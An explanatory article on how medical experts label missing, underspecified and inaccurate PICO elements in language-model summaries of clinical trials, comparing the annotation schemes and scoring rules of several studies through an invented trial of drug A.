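# How experts classify omissions and inaccuracies in AI summaries of clinical trials

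## Clinical trials, PICO elements and checking a summary against its source

Language models now write summaries of clinical trials for doctors and patients. A summary can contradict the trial report or leave out a detail that the reader needed. To learn how often each happens, researchers ask people with medical training to compare summaries with the original reports, part by part, and label what they find. The labels are harder to apply than they look, because someone must first decide which text the summary should be checked against and how much detail its readers need.

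Automatic summaries are attractive partly because they save time. *ReLay* (2026), a study of plain-language summaries tailored to individual readers, cites estimates that a medical writer spends an average of more than 165 minutes on a plain-language summary, and that working with a language model cuts drafting time by over 40%.

### The randomised trial and its abstract

A randomised controlled trial is an experiment that tests a treatment on people. Investigators recruit participants who meet set criteria and randomly assign them to receive either the treatment or a comparison, such as an older treatment or a placebo (an inactive look-alike). Random assignment should make the groups similar in everything except the treatment, so a later difference between them probably comes from the treatment. Where possible, investigators also keep participants and the staff who measure results from knowing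 who is in which group, which is called blinding. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), the companion to the main international guideline on reporting trials, describes well-run randomised trials as the most reliable evidence on the benefits of healthcare interventions.

Many readers never get past the abstract, the summary of a few hundred words at the start of the report. Hopewell, Clarke and colleagues (2008), in *CONSORT for Reporting Randomized Controlled Trials in Journal and Conference Abstracts*, point out that health professionals in some parts of the world have easy access to nothing else. The 2025 guideline lists what an abstract should contain: who could take part and where, what each group was due to receive, how participants were randomly assigned, who was blinded to the assignment, and how many people were randomised and analysed.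 It should also give the result for the primary outcome (the one the investigators chose in advance as most important), with the size of the effect and its precision, and any important harms. All of this can fit in a short abstract. A trial in Senegal, which the 2008 paper quotes as good practice, enrolled patients older than 15 with newly diagnosed tuberculosis of the lungs at 16 government health centres. Its abstract reports that treatment succeeded in 682 of 778 patients (88%) in the intervention group and 563 of 744 (76%) in the control group.

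An invented trial of drug A will serve as the example from here on. Investigators recruit 240 adults aged 60 or over who have both type 2 diabetes and chronic kidney disease. They randomly assign each participant to take either 10 mg of drug A or a placebo daily for 24 weeks. The primary outcome is HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar expressed as a percentage. The secondary outcome is episodes of low blood sugar, a known danger of some diabetes drugs. HbA1c falls 0.6 percentage points more on drug A than on placebo. Episodes of low blood sugar do not differ significantly between the groups, meaning that chance could plausibly explain any difference seen.

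### The four PICO elements

PICO stands for Population, Intervention, Comparator and Outcome, the four parts that define the question a clinical trial asks.

| Element | What it covers | In the drug A trial |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Who took part: their condition, number and characteristics | 240 adults aged 60 or over with type 2 diabetes and chronic kidney disease |
| Intervention | The treatment under test | Drug A, 10 mg daily for 24 weeks |
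| Comparator | What the other group received | Placebo for 24 weeks |
| Outcome | What the investigators measured | HbA1c (primary); episodes of low blood sugar (secondary) |

The scheme is older than language models and was first meant to help busy doctors. In *The Well-built Clinical Question*, Richardson, Wilson and colleagues (1995) wanted clinicians to turn a vague worry about a patient into a question precise enough to search the literature with. For example, a doctor who wonders about a shorter course of antibiotics for a student's sinusitis should ask whether, in adults with acute maxillary sinusitis, a 3-day course of a named drug cures as many people as a 10-day course, with fewer side effects and lower costs. Richardson and colleagues described the four-part "anatomy" of a question without using the acronym, but the Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine (CEBM) in Oxford credits their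 article as the first example of framing a question with PICO. CEBM traces the idea of an anatomy to a 1993 guide in the medical journal *JAMA*.

PICO describes a question, so none of its four elements covers the answer, such as the 0.6-point fall in HbA1c. In *FACTPICO* (Joseph, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a collection of 345 machine-written plain-language summaries with expert ratings, annotators therefore judged the reported findings separately from the four elements.

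The comparator is also hard to classify. Richardson and colleagues asked for one only "when relevant", since their scheme also covered questions about diagnosis and prognosis, whereas a randomised trial always has one. Shaib, Li and colleagues (2023) asked annotators about population, intervention and outcome, and treated a comparator missing from the summary as a gap in the description of the intervention. Their paper, *Summarizing, Simplifying, and Synthesizing Medical Evidence Using GPT-3 (with Varying Success)*, was the forerunner of FACTPICO. Joseph and colleagues gave the comparator its own rating.

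### Faithful to the source, or true of the world

A summary is faithful if its source supports what it says. The source is the text annotators check the summary against, which for trials is usually the abstract. Checking whether a summary is true takes evidence beyond the source. For example, a summary of the drug A trial might add that diabetes is a common cause of kidney disease, which is true but unfaithful if nothing in the abstract supports it. If the abstract misprinted 10 mg as 100 mg and the summary repeated the error, the summary would be faithful but wrong.

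Researchers use the word "hallucination" for both failures. *FaithBench* (2024), a test set of errors in machine summaries, illustrates the narrower sense with a passage in which water has a smell. A summary that calls water odourless counts as a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, even though it is correct.

Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, had already separated the question of whether a source supports a statement from whether the statement is true. Their annotators read one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC news articles and marked every stretch of words that the article did not support. Some of these misused material from the article ("intrinsic" hallucinations) and others added material from outside it ("extrinsic" hallucinations). The researchers then checked whether the unsupported material was true.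 One system correctly supplied the year 2016 for a London election that the article had left undated, but more than 90% of the extrinsic additions were erroneous. Maynez and colleagues still argued for accepting true additions that improve a summary, and plain-language summaries of trials depend on that allowance. For example, a writer who replaces "third molars" with "wisdom teeth" adds something that only an annotator with outside knowledge can confirm is right.

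The opposite case, a summary that is faithful to its source but misleading, is more worrying in medicine. Trial abstracts sometimes contain "spin", wording that makes a treatment look better than the results warrant. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used 30 abstracts that played up the treatment in cancer trials, although the trials had found no significant benefit on any primary outcome. Each was paired with a version that earlier researchers had rewritten neutrally. One rewrite changed the conclusion that the treatment was "at least as effective" as its comparator to "not more effective". Twenty-two language models wrote plain-language summaries of both versions, and three models read only the summaries and rated from 0 to 10 how likely the treatment was to benefit patients. Summaries of the spun abstracts scored between 2.5 and 4.3 points higher on average,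 depending on which model rated them.

These figures are a poor guide to how much the summaries would mislead a human reader, because the judges were models and the gap varied more with the judge than with the model that wrote the summary. They do show that the spin survived simplification, since the judges saw only the summaries. An annotator who compared such a summary with its spun abstract might find no error to mark.

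Abstracts can misrepresent trials in ways other than spin. Hopewell and colleagues cite studies that found claims in abstracts that were inconsistent with the full article or absent from it. Specialists who judged summaries for *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026) warned against repeating errors from the source. Their concern is reasonable, but comparing a summary with an abstract cannot show whether the abstract is right. When annotators rate PICO elements against the abstract, they measure faithfulness, so a summary can get a perfect rating even if the trial was bad or the write-up slanted.

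### What an annotation records

An annotation is a recorded judgement about a piece of text. Its meaning depends on who the annotator is, what they see, how much text they judge at a time and which labels they can choose from.

In the study by Shaib and colleagues, three people with medical training, recruited through the freelance platform Upwork, each assessed summaries of 100 trials. For each trial, they saw the title and abstract, a key result extracted by software, and two summaries, one technical and one in plain language. Each trial took them 15 to 20 minutes. They gave each element a label from a list, such as missing, underspecified or inaccurate. They also highlighted spans (stretches of words) that contradicted the abstract or introduced something new. Finally, they judged the summary as a whole, for instance by stating whether it contained no errors, a minor error or a major one.

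The unit of annotation determines which faults annotators can find. Consider this one-sentence summary of the invented trial: "Drug A lowered blood sugar in older adults with diabetes." An annotator who judges whole sentences will probably call it supported, and one who highlights false spans will find nothing to highlight. An annotator who checks each PICO element will notice that the summary leaves out the population's kidney disease and omits the comparator. An omission leaves no words to mark, so annotators need a list of what the summary should contain, and PICO gives them four elements to check.

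Another way to catch omissions is to split text into atomic facts, statements small enough to be either supported or not, and compare them in both directions. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) describes this method for conclusions about health evidence. A precision check tests whether a trusted source supports each fact in the AI's conclusion, which exposes inaccuracies. A recall check tests whether the AI's conclusion supports each fact that should be there, which exposes omissions. The method is more fine-grained than PICO, but it counts a missing dose and a missing funding source equally unless someone ranks the facts by importance.

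Joseph and colleagues employed two fifth-year medical students as annotators and had them write a reason for every rating. In one case, an annotator accepted a description that left out a second drug given to both groups, and explained that the gap did not seem very important, a doubt that a label alone would have hidden. *PERCS* (2025), a dataset of biomedical summaries for different kinds of reader, has annotators highlight each faulty segment, tag it with an error type and suggest a correction where needed. Medical knowledge matters most for errors that the source cannot settle, and the *PERCS* guidelines therefore leave wrong definitions and wrong background information to "expert judgment".

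### Why one accuracy score is too little

A single average score, which a developer or hospital might want when choosing between models, hides differences between PICO elements. In FACTPICO, GPT-4's summaries averaged 3.33 across the four elements and the findings, on a scale from 1 (missing) to 4 (accurate). They averaged 3.56 for outcomes and 3.52 for interventions, but 3.20 for comparators and 3.12 for populations. The population score, GPT-4's lowest, matters because doctors need to know who was studied to decide whether a trial applies to their patient.

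The ranking of models is misleading as well. Alpaca, a much smaller model, had the highest average, 3.53, largely because it copied from the abstracts. Its summaries were no easier to read than the originals, which defeats the purpose of a plain-language summary. The average also excludes added information. Annotators counted 53 false additions in GPT-4's summaries and 8 in Alpaca's, a difference that matters to patients.

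More recent work keeps the scores separate. *Faithful by Design* (2026) used six measures of faithfulness for trial summaries aimed at three audiences. Unsupported claims had the worst mean score, 1.55, followed by factual accuracy at 2.29. Developers can use this breakdown because unsupported claims and wrong figures need different fixes. The evidence is thin, though, because a single annotator scored 51 summaries, and it is unknown whether a second annotator would have agreed.

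A summary that says very little can also score well on accuracy if the score counts only false statements. In *Appraising the Potential Uses and Harms of Large Language Models*, Yun, Marshall and colleagues (2023) showed machine-written evidence reviews to 16 experts in systematic reviewing, and eight of them complained that the texts were too broad. One, an epidemiologist, thought the statements in a sample were probably correct but did not say "too much either".

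### Technical and plain-language summaries

How much a summary has to contain depends on its reader. A technical summary is for people with medical training, who can use an effect size and want to know how precise it is, while a plain-language summary is for everyone else. Pitcher, Mitchell and Hughes (2022), in *Template and guidance for writing a Cochrane Plain language summary*, tell writers to leave out confidence intervals (the statistical ranges that express precision), explain any technical terms they cannot avoid, and make no recommendations for or against a treatment. Their guidance is for Cochrane's reviews of many studies, but the same distinction applies to summaries of single trials. Leaving out a confidence interval is good practice in a plain-language summary, even though it would be a gap in a technical one.

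Plain-language summaries still need certain details. European Union law lists ten things that a lay summary of a clinical trial must contain, in an annex entitled *Content of the Summary of the Results of the Clinical Trial*. They include the number of participants, their age and gender breakdown, the criteria for inclusion and exclusion, and adverse reactions with their frequency. A lay summary of the drug A trial that left out the kidney disease would not meet these requirements. By contrast, according to a survey cited in *ReLay*, only 5.1% of leading health journals give written instructions for plain-language summaries, and the instructions vary a good deal.

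Shaib and colleagues dealt with this by changing the follow-up questions. When annotators found an element underspecified in a technical summary, they could choose reasons such as a missing sample size or dosage. For plain-language summaries the reasons were coarser, such as "patients" where the abstract had patients with depression. The plain-language summaries had fewer omissions and slightly more errors than the technical ones. Shaib and colleagues describe the plain-language questions as simpler, which may explain some of the difference in omissions, so the two counts are not directly comparable.

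### The age of the evidence

The founding studies tested models from 2022 to 2024. Shaib and colleagues used a version of GPT-3 from late 2022, and Joseph and colleagues used GPT-4, Llama-2 and Alpaca, all from 2023. The newest of the 22 models in the spin study date from 2024. Much stronger models have since replaced all of these, so the studies' error rates no longer describe current models.

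## Missing, underspecified and inaccurate elements

A summary can fail on a PICO element in three ways. The element is missing if the summary does not mention it. It is underspecified if the summary mentions it truthfully but leaves out detail the reader needs. It is inaccurate if the summary contains a statement about it that the source contradicts or does not support. Missing and underspecified elements are both omissions.

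The table gives an example sentence about the drug A trial for each failure. Most of the sentences have other gaps (only one gives a dose, and that dose is wrong), but each is meant to illustrate only the element in its row.

| Element | Missing | Underspecified | Inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | "Drug A lowered HbA1c more than placebo did." | "In older adults with diabetes, drug A lowered HbA1c more than placebo did." | "In adults with type 1 diabetes, drug A lowered HbA1c more than placebo did." |
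| Intervention | "HbA1c fell in older adults with diabetes and kidney disease." | "A drug lowered HbA1c more than placebo did." | "Drug A, at 100 mg a day, lowered HbA1c more than placebo did." |
| Comparator | "Drug A lowered HbA1c." | "Drug A lowered HbA1c more than the control treatment did." | "Drug A lowered HbA1c more than metformin did." |
| Outcome | "Drug A worked better than placebo." | "Drug A improved blood test results more than placebo did." | "Drug A lowered blood pressure more than placebo did." |

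### Why "underspecified" is the hardest label

An annotator can usually tell that an element is missing or inaccurate by comparing the summary with the source. To call it underspecified, the annotator also needs a view of what the reader needs. Vendeville, Ermakova and De Loor (2025), in *Resource for Error Analysis in Text Simplification*, express the difference in terms of sets. They break a text into facts, each made of a subject, a relation and an object, such as "participants – took – drug A". Let S be the facts in the source, G the facts in the generated text, and I the facts that matter for the reader and purpose in question. Then:

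- Lost content is (S ∩ I) \ G: the facts that are in the source and matter, but are absent from the generated text.
- A contradiction is an on-topic fact in G that conflicts with some fact in S.

An annotator can find contradictions by comparing the two texts. Identifying lost content also depends on I, the information that matters, which neither text lists. For example, the source for the drug A trial includes the participants' kidney disease, but the summary "in older adults with diabetes" omits it. This omission is a failure only if the kidney disease belongs in I. Vendeville and colleagues accept that I changes with the audience. They give the example of a language learner, who may not need a technical detail that a non-expert needs to understand the document.

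Their category of contradictions is narrower than "inaccurate" as defined above, which also covers unsupported additions. For example, a summary would be inaccurate if it said the drug A trial took place in Sweden when the abstract named no country.

Vendeville and colleagues collected 2,659 annotations of sentences that language models had simplified from scientific abstracts. Annotators marked 19.6% of them as losing content and 13.5% as contradicting the source. The abstracts came from telecoms and artificial intelligence as well as medicine, so these are not error rates for trial summaries.

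The unit of annotation also affects which label a gap receives. In *InfoLossQA*, Trienes, Joseph and colleagues (2024) studied what information was lost when GPT-4 simplified 104 trial abstracts. They distinguished deletion, where a piece of information is absent, from oversimplification, where it is included but so vague that it may lose its meaning. These categories resemble "missing" and "underspecified", but they apply to pieces of information rather than whole elements. If a summary describes older adults with diabetes and kidney disease only as "older adults with diabetes", the kidney disease is a deleted piece of information, which leaves the population element underspecified.

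Annotators in that study imagined a patient who could benefit from understanding the trial, and wrote a question and answer for each loss of information that might matter to that patient. Of the 1,000 questions, 74.1% concerned oversimplification and 25.9% deletion. For example, one abstract reported better functioning of an artery in the arm, which GPT-4 simplified to better "arm function". Whether such a vague phrase is still true is disputed. Trienes and colleagues traced 41.7% of the questions to the methods sections of the abstracts and only 3.5% to the conclusions. A model can therefore preserve a trial's main message while omitting or oversimplifying how the investigators reached it.

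### The survey that Shaib and colleagues used

Shaib and colleagues applied the three labels to trial summaries. They sampled 100 reports of randomised trials published after 28 November 2022, when OpenAI released the version of GPT-3 they tested, so the reports could not have been in its training data. They gave the model each abstract with a short instruction and no examples. The instruction for the technical summary was "Summarize the above." For the plain-language summary, the model had to continue a text in which someone rephrases the passage for a fifth grader (about ten years old). Neither instruction specified which details to include.

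The three annotators judged each trial's technical summary first and then its plain-language summary, which gave 300 sets of judgements. They chose from the same six options for the population, the intervention and the outcome. The examples in this table are invented.

| Option | Example for the population of the drug A trial |
|---|---|
| Not mentioned (missing) | No reference to the participants |
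| Mentioned, but described completely inaccurately | "Children with asthma" |
| Mentioned, but described somewhat inaccurately | "240 adults aged 50 or over with type 2 diabetes and chronic kidney disease" |
| Mentioned, and described accurately | "240 adults aged 60 or over with type 2 diabetes and chronic kidney disease" |
| Underspecified | "Older adults with diabetes" |
| Not applicable | None, because the trial has a population |

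The first four options run from worst to best, but "underspecified" does not fit on that scale. The survey had no written definition of it, so each annotator had to decide how much detail was enough. The survey also had no option for a description that was inaccurate and also left out detail. For example, "Adults aged 50 or over with diabetes" gets the age wrong and leaves out the kidney disease, so two annotators could reasonably label it differently.

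The follow-up question about underspecified elements, which offered different reasons for the two kinds of summary, produced these answers.

| Element | Reasons recorded for technical summaries | Reasons recorded for plain-language summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Omits sample size: 41; omits demographic information: 0; other: 1 | Missing key details: 2; missing completely: 1; inaccurate: 0; other: 1 |
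| Intervention | Does not describe comparator: 2; omits dosage or other detail of administration: 1; other: 0 | Missing comparator: 2; missing completely: 1; inaccurate: 0; other: 2 |
| Outcome | Omits one or more of several outcomes: 8; omits specific measurements of a broad outcome: 4; other: 0 | Missing some outcomes: 3; missing key details: 1; missing completely: 0; inaccurate: 0; other: 0 |
| Total | 57 | 13 |

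### How much of the finding is sample size

The annotators rated most of the summaries as coherent, useful and true to the key results. GPT-3's errors were usually minor mistakes or missing details, and it underspecified elements more often than it described them inaccurately. Shaib and colleagues suggest that copying may be one reason. In over 70% of the summaries, GPT-3 copied at least a quarter of the sentences verbatim or nearly verbatim from the source. Copying some sentences and dropping others rarely introduces false statements, but it omits the information in the dropped sentences.

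The finding depends heavily on omitted sample sizes, which account for 41 of the 57 reasons (72%) recorded for technical summaries and all but one of the reasons concerning the population. Without them, 16 reasons remain across three elements and 100 summaries, and half of those are omitted outcomes.

The text of the paper gives no matching total for inaccurate elements, so it is hard to tell whether underspecification would still be more common than inaccuracy if sample size were excluded. Trienes and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the GPT-3 study, put the error rate in that study at under 10% of summaries. If that is right, omissions would probably still be more common, but only slightly. The comparison is rough because one figure is based on reasons and the other on summaries.

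The count of 41 articles is uncertain because the tables do not show how many of the three annotators had to choose a reason for an article to be counted. One annotator who was strict about sample size could have produced much of the total, and agreement among the three was only moderate (an average kappa of 0.59). Shaib and colleagues released all their annotations, so other researchers could check this.

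Leaving out the sample size can mislead readers, especially when the trial is small. One of the trials was a pilot study that tested Xbox Kinect games as training for ten adolescents with cerebral palsy, five in each group. GPT-3's summary reported significant improvements over conventional training but mentioned neither the number of participants nor that the trial was a pilot. A doctor who read it could easily mistake the result for much stronger evidence than it was. The same omission would mislead far less in a trial with thousands of participants, and this example doesn't settle whether every summary must state the number.

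Sample size also explains most of the gap between the technical summaries' total of 57 and the plain-language summaries' total of 13. The plain-language list had no option for sample size, which makes those summaries look far more complete. Excluding sample size from the technical list reduces its total to 16.

The totals indicate little about how complete a summary is. For example, the paper includes a technical and a plain-language summary of a trial of blood pressure targets in people with coronary artery disease, and neither gives the number of participants. The plain-language summary explains that the trial compared a target of 120 mmHg with one of 140, whereas the technical one refers only to "intensive BP treatment". By the definitions above, only the technical summary underspecifies the intervention.

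### Faults in the survey

The survey's categories overlap. When annotators called an element of a plain-language summary underspecified, they could give "missing completely" or "inaccurate" as the reason, although both were already separate answers to the main question. They never chose "inaccurate" as a reason, but they chose "missing completely" twice, once for a population and once for an intervention. Those two elements are therefore recorded as underspecified in the main answer and as missing in the reason. Two cases hardly change this study's results, but a larger study that reused the list could have many more.

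The comparator is a bigger problem because it had no question of its own. An annotator could record its absence only by first marking the intervention as underspecified. Someone who read "10 mg of drug A daily for 24 weeks" might reasonably mark the intervention as accurate, leaving the missing placebo unrecorded. A wrong comparator was even harder to record. If a summary wrongly named metformin as the comparator, its description of drug A could still be accurate, so the annotator would have to record the mistake under the general question about errors or by highlighting the words. The four missing comparators in the follow-up answers are therefore best read as a minimum.

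The survey also asked about omissions "unrelated to the population, intervention, or outcome", but the appendix describes this question as a check for omitted information about those three elements. A missing sample size would therefore count as an omission under the appendix's explanation but not under the question's wording. The possible answers were "no omission", "minor" or "major", and the paper's general comparison of omissions with errors seems to rest on ratings of this kind.

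The main text and the appendix disagree about how plain-language summaries compared with technical ones. According to the main text, the plain-language summaries had fewer omissions and slightly more errors. According to the appendix, they had fewer errors, and more omissions outside the areas that the survey treated as important. The most likely explanation is that "error" has two meanings. In the main text it seems to mean a false statement. The appendix tables use "type of error" as the heading for the follow-up reasons, nearly all of which are omissions, so "fewer errors" there may only mean that annotators gave 13 reasons for plain-language summaries and 57 for technical ones. The extra omissions may refer to the answer "other", which annotators chose three times for plain-language summaries and once for technical ones. If "error" does have two meanings, the main text is the better guide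 to how often GPT-3 made false statements.

### One newsletter, two scoring rules

A more recent evaluation shows how much a score can depend on how missing details are classified. Zorcic, Bartsch and colleagues (2026), in *Trial Files*, assessed a newsletter that sends AI-written trial summaries to doctors in general internal medicine. They analysed the summaries twice, under different rules.

In the larger analysis, one reviewer compared summaries of 96 abstracts with the originals. A detail counted as accurate only if it was "both present and correctly represented" in the summary, so omitted details counted as inaccurate. The researchers tried a short prompt, "Summarize this abstract", and a detailed one that specified which trial elements to include and told the model to leave out anything the abstract did not report.

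For the later analysis, another reviewer checked 30 summaries from September and October 2025 for hallucinations, which the researchers defined as fabricated, incorrect or unsupported statements. The reviewer gave each detail one of three codes:

- Y if the summary differed from the abstract.
- N if the summary matched the abstract, or correctly stated that the abstract did not report the detail.
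- NA if the abstract contained the detail and the summary did not.

Only a Y counted as a hallucination, so an absent detail did not affect the score.

| Detail | Accurate, short prompt (96 abstracts) | Accurate, detailed prompt (96 abstracts) | Hallucinated (30 summaries, late 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample size | 44.8% | 85.4% | 3.3% |
| Patient population | 91.7% | 97.9% | 0% |
| Intervention | – | – | 0% |
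| Comparator | 75.8% | 94.7% | 6.7% |
| Primary outcome | 84.4% | 92.7% | 3.3% |
| Blinding | 59.7% | 92.2% | 0% |
| Study phase | 54.5% | 97.1% | – |
| Use of a placebo | – | – | 0% |

The failure rates for sample size, 14.6% under the detailed prompt and 3.3% in the last column, are not comparable because only the first counts omissions as failures. Suppose that 19 of 30 summaries give the sample size correctly, one gives it wrongly and ten leave it out. Under the rule for the 96 abstracts, accuracy is 19 out of 30, or 63%. Under the rule for late 2025, the hallucination rate is one in 30, or 3.3%, the figure that Zorcic and colleagues report. They do not report how many details were coded NA, so their 3.3% would be the same whether the other 29 summaries all gave the sample size or all left it out. The model also changed, to GPT-4o mini from February 2025.

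The late-2025 figures suggest that false statements about these details were rare. The reviewer found four: two about comparators, one about a sample size and one about a primary outcome. But with only 30 summaries, the true rate could be as high as about 10% even for details where the reviewer found no hallucinations.

The short prompt was almost the same as the one Shaib and colleagues used, and its summaries also often failed on sample size. The detailed prompt nearly doubled the score. The scoring rule does not distinguish missing numbers from wrong ones, but an instruction about what to include is more likely to have made the model state the number than correct it. If so, many of the sample sizes missing from GPT-3's summaries were left out because the prompt did not ask for them.

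### Other ways to count a missing detail

The code "not applicable" can mean different things in different datasets. In Joseph and colleagues' annotation guidelines, "N/A" was for studies that had no such element to report, for example an observational study without a comparator. Zorcic and colleagues used "NA" when the abstract included a detail that the summary omitted. Anyone who pooled the two datasets and discarded the "not applicable" answers would lose real omissions from Zorcic and colleagues' data.

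Some scales combine omission and inaccuracy in a single grade. Joseph and colleagues' second-lowest rating covers elements that are severely inaccurate, lack a critical descriptor (a detail readers need to understand the trial), or both. In *Faithful by Design*, the lowest of three scores can mean a fabricated result, an unsupported claim or a material omission. A developer who saw only that score would not know whether to make the model add details or stop inventing them.

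Other methods cannot detect omissions. Stenzl, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries*, had language models extract facts from summaries of cancer research and check each one against the original title and abstract. They found a hallucination rate of 9.6% in machine-written scientific summaries. This method measures precision, so it only checks facts that the summary includes. Human experts who reviewed some of the facts could choose "Fact partly ok", but the researchers merged that answer with "Fact ok".

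This summary of the drug A trial omits only the number of participants, which was 240: "In adults aged 60 or over with type 2 diabetes and chronic kidney disease, 10 mg of drug A daily for 24 weeks lowered HbA1c more than placebo did, with no significant difference in episodes of low blood sugar." Experts would probably classify the omission as follows.

| Scheme | How it would treat the missing number |
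|---|---|
| Shaib and colleagues, technical summary | Population underspecified, because the summary omits the sample size |
| Shaib and colleagues, plain-language summary | Population accurate, or underspecified for an "other" reason |
| Zorcic and colleagues, 96 abstracts | Sample size inaccurate |
| Zorcic and colleagues, late 2025 | Sample size NA, with no effect on the hallucination rate |
| Stenzl and colleagues | No fact to check |

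Scoring errors and omissions separately keeps the two from being confused. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization*, reviewers gave each summary one score for correctness and one for completeness, starting each at 10 and subtracting a point per flaw. Incomplete statements and missing concepts both counted against completeness. The summaries drew on many papers, so reviewers were not checking them against a single abstract. GPT-4o scored 8.16 for correctness and 8.26 for completeness, while Llama 3.1 scored 8.56 and 7.86. Llama lost fewer points than GPT-4o for errors and more for omissions, but both models averaged 8.21 across the two scores.

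## When a vaguer description counts as an error

Suppose a summary replaces "10 mg of drug A daily" from the trial's abstract with "a diabetes drug". The new phrase is true but omits the drug's name and dose. Four groups of researchers would each label it differently.

Shaib and colleagues labelled this kind of description "underspecified", a separate category from "inaccurate". Otmakhova, Verspoor and colleagues (2022), in *The patient is more dead than alive*, would call it a factual error, as they do any term broader or narrower than the original. On Joseph and colleagues' four-point scale, it would probably get a 3, the grade for an element described "somewhat inaccurately or vaguely". Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, would classify it as an omission. They studied how models reason about patient records, not trial summaries,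 and used OpenAI's o3 model to find faults in the reasoning. Their instructions to o3 include a very similar example, in which a model writes "antibiotic given" although the record specifies 1 g of ceftriaxone every 24 hours.

| Scheme | Label for "a diabetes drug" | Another fault with the same label |
|---|---|---|
| Shaib and colleagues | Intervention underspecified | None that is false |
| Otmakhova and colleagues | Factual error | The wrong drug |
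| Joseph and colleagues | Probably 3 out of 4 | A slightly wrong dose |
| Wu and colleagues | Omission | No mention of the drug at all |

The last scheme also has overlapping categories, because o3 could flag the same vague phrase as both an omission and incomplete reasoning, which covers "vague generalities where specifics are required". A clinical expert who checked a sample of the verdicts agreed with about 98% of the omission flags. This agreement confirms that something was missing, but not that omission was a better label than incompleteness.

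### The case for a separate label

The argument for separating vague descriptions from false ones has four premises, one of which is that summaries have to leave things out. The abstracts Joseph and colleagues studied averaged 344 tokens (words or parts of words), and GPT-4's summaries of them averaged 163. If every lost detail counted as a factual error, every summary would have one, and the label would no longer distinguish good summaries from bad ones.

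A broader description can still be true. If a source says only that patients took drug A, a summary can correctly say they took a diabetes drug, because drug A is one. The more precise "100 mg of drug A" would be unsupported because the source gives no dose.

Editors also have to fix vague and false descriptions differently, by adding detail to the vague ones and correcting the false ones. A prompt that lists the details to include, like the one Zorcic and colleagues used, may do little to stop a model from getting doses wrong.

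Annotators find lost detail with a recall check, which starts from the source, and false statements with a precision check, which starts from the summary. An annotator who does only one of these checks will miss faults of the other kind.

The label "underspecified" is harder to apply, however, because it depends on what the reader needs. Otmakhova and colleagues' annotators only had to decide whether two terms meant the same thing, and different people are more likely to agree on that. With Joseph and colleagues' combined grade, annotators also don't have to decide whether a loose phrase is vague or slightly wrong. Another researcher could separate the two faults later, but only by reading the annotators' written reasons one at a time.

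The premises about length, repair and searching are hard to dispute. The premise that a broader description is still true is weak, because whether the description is true depends on the sentence it appears in.

### When a broader description claims too much

"Some people with diabetes improved on drug A" is true if any participant improved, but "Drug A lowers blood sugar in people with diabetes" claims more than the trial showed. Both sentences describe the population as "people with diabetes", so experts cannot distinguish them by labeling only the population.

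Suppose a trial studied adults aged 60 or over with type 2 diabetes and chronic kidney disease. If some of these patients improved, then some people with diabetes improved. But a result for the group as a whole does not cover people with diabetes outside that group, such as a 30-year-old with healthy kidneys.

Trials mostly report averages, and an average does not carry over to a larger group either. If a fraction w of people with diabetes belong to T, the average effect across D is:

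w × (effect in T) + (1 − w) × (effect in everyone else in D)

The trial of drug A measured its effect only in people with diabetes and impaired kidneys, where it lowered HbA1c by 0.6 percentage points. The average effect across everyone with diabetes can't be determined from this trial. If, for example, one in five people with diabetes had impaired kidneys and the drug did nothing for the rest, the average fall would be 0.2 × 0.6, or 0.12 points. If the drug worked better in people with healthy kidneys, the average fall would be more than 0.6 points.

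The table shows whether a statement that is true of the group in the trial must also be true of a broader or narrower group.

| Statement about the group | Broader group | Narrower group |
|---|---|---|
| Some of its members improved | Yes | No |
| It improved on average | No | No |
| All its members improved | No | Yes |

The same reasoning applies to the other PICO elements. If drug A lowered HbA1c in a trial, "a diabetes drug lowered HbA1c" is true, but "diabetes drugs lower HbA1c" is a claim about a whole class of treatments. "Better than other treatments" claims more than "better than placebo".

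Many sentences in summaries could mean either "some" or "all". Linguists call a sentence such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events" a generic because it describes a whole category in the present tense, without a word like "some" or "most". Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Generics in science communication* that a generic can refer to some, many or all members of the category. They asked 432 people how widely 18 research conclusions from psychology and biomedicine applied, on a five-point scale from "only to the people studied" to "all people". Different participants saw the same conclusion as a generic, in the past tense or with a hedge such as "might".

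Participants took the generics to apply more widely than the other versions, though to differing degrees. Psychologists rated generics 0.32 points lower than laypeople did, and biomedical researchers rated them 0.48 points lower. Two language models also answered the questions and rated generics higher than laypeople did, ChatGPT-5 by 0.25 points and DeepSeek-V3.1 by 0.53.

These gaps are modest, but they matter because annotators of trial summaries usually have medical training. An annotator may read "drug A lowers blood sugar in people with diabetes" as loose shorthand for the trial's result and call it vague, but a patient with type 1 diabetes may think it applies to them. For plain-language summaries, annotators should therefore judge such a sentence by how a lay reader would understand it.

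### Labelling the element and the conclusion separately

Experts can ask separately whether an element of the summary, such as the population, is underspecified and whether the conclusion is overgeneralised. "Drug A lowers blood sugar in people with diabetes" underspecifies the population and overgeneralises the conclusion, so the conclusion is inaccurate. "Drug A lowered blood sugar in a trial of older people with diabetes" still underspecifies the population, but its conclusion is acceptable because the sentence only reports what happened in the trial.

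This works only if the second question is about scope. To rate the findings, Joseph and colleagues' annotators compared a result highlighted in the abstract with the summary. But a highlighted result might read "HbA1c fell more on drug A than on placebo", with no mention of who took part. An annotator could then rate the finding as accurate and the population as vague, and nobody would record that the summary had extended the result to everyone with diabetes. One of the grades for findings also combines vagueness with error, "Vague/Slightly Inaccurate". It would be better to ask whether the trial studied the people, treatment and outcome for which the summary claims the result.

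Joseph and colleagues give a harder example. Participants in a nutrition trial received either general advice on healthy eating or one of several levels of personalised advice. One level included a test for a gene that affects how much folate, a vitamin important for heart health, people need. GPT-4's summary omitted the general advice, which was the comparator, and reduced the personalised advice to telling people whether they had the gene. It concluded that knowing about the gene "didn't make people eat healthier". Joseph and colleagues thought these omissions made the actual result impossible to understand.

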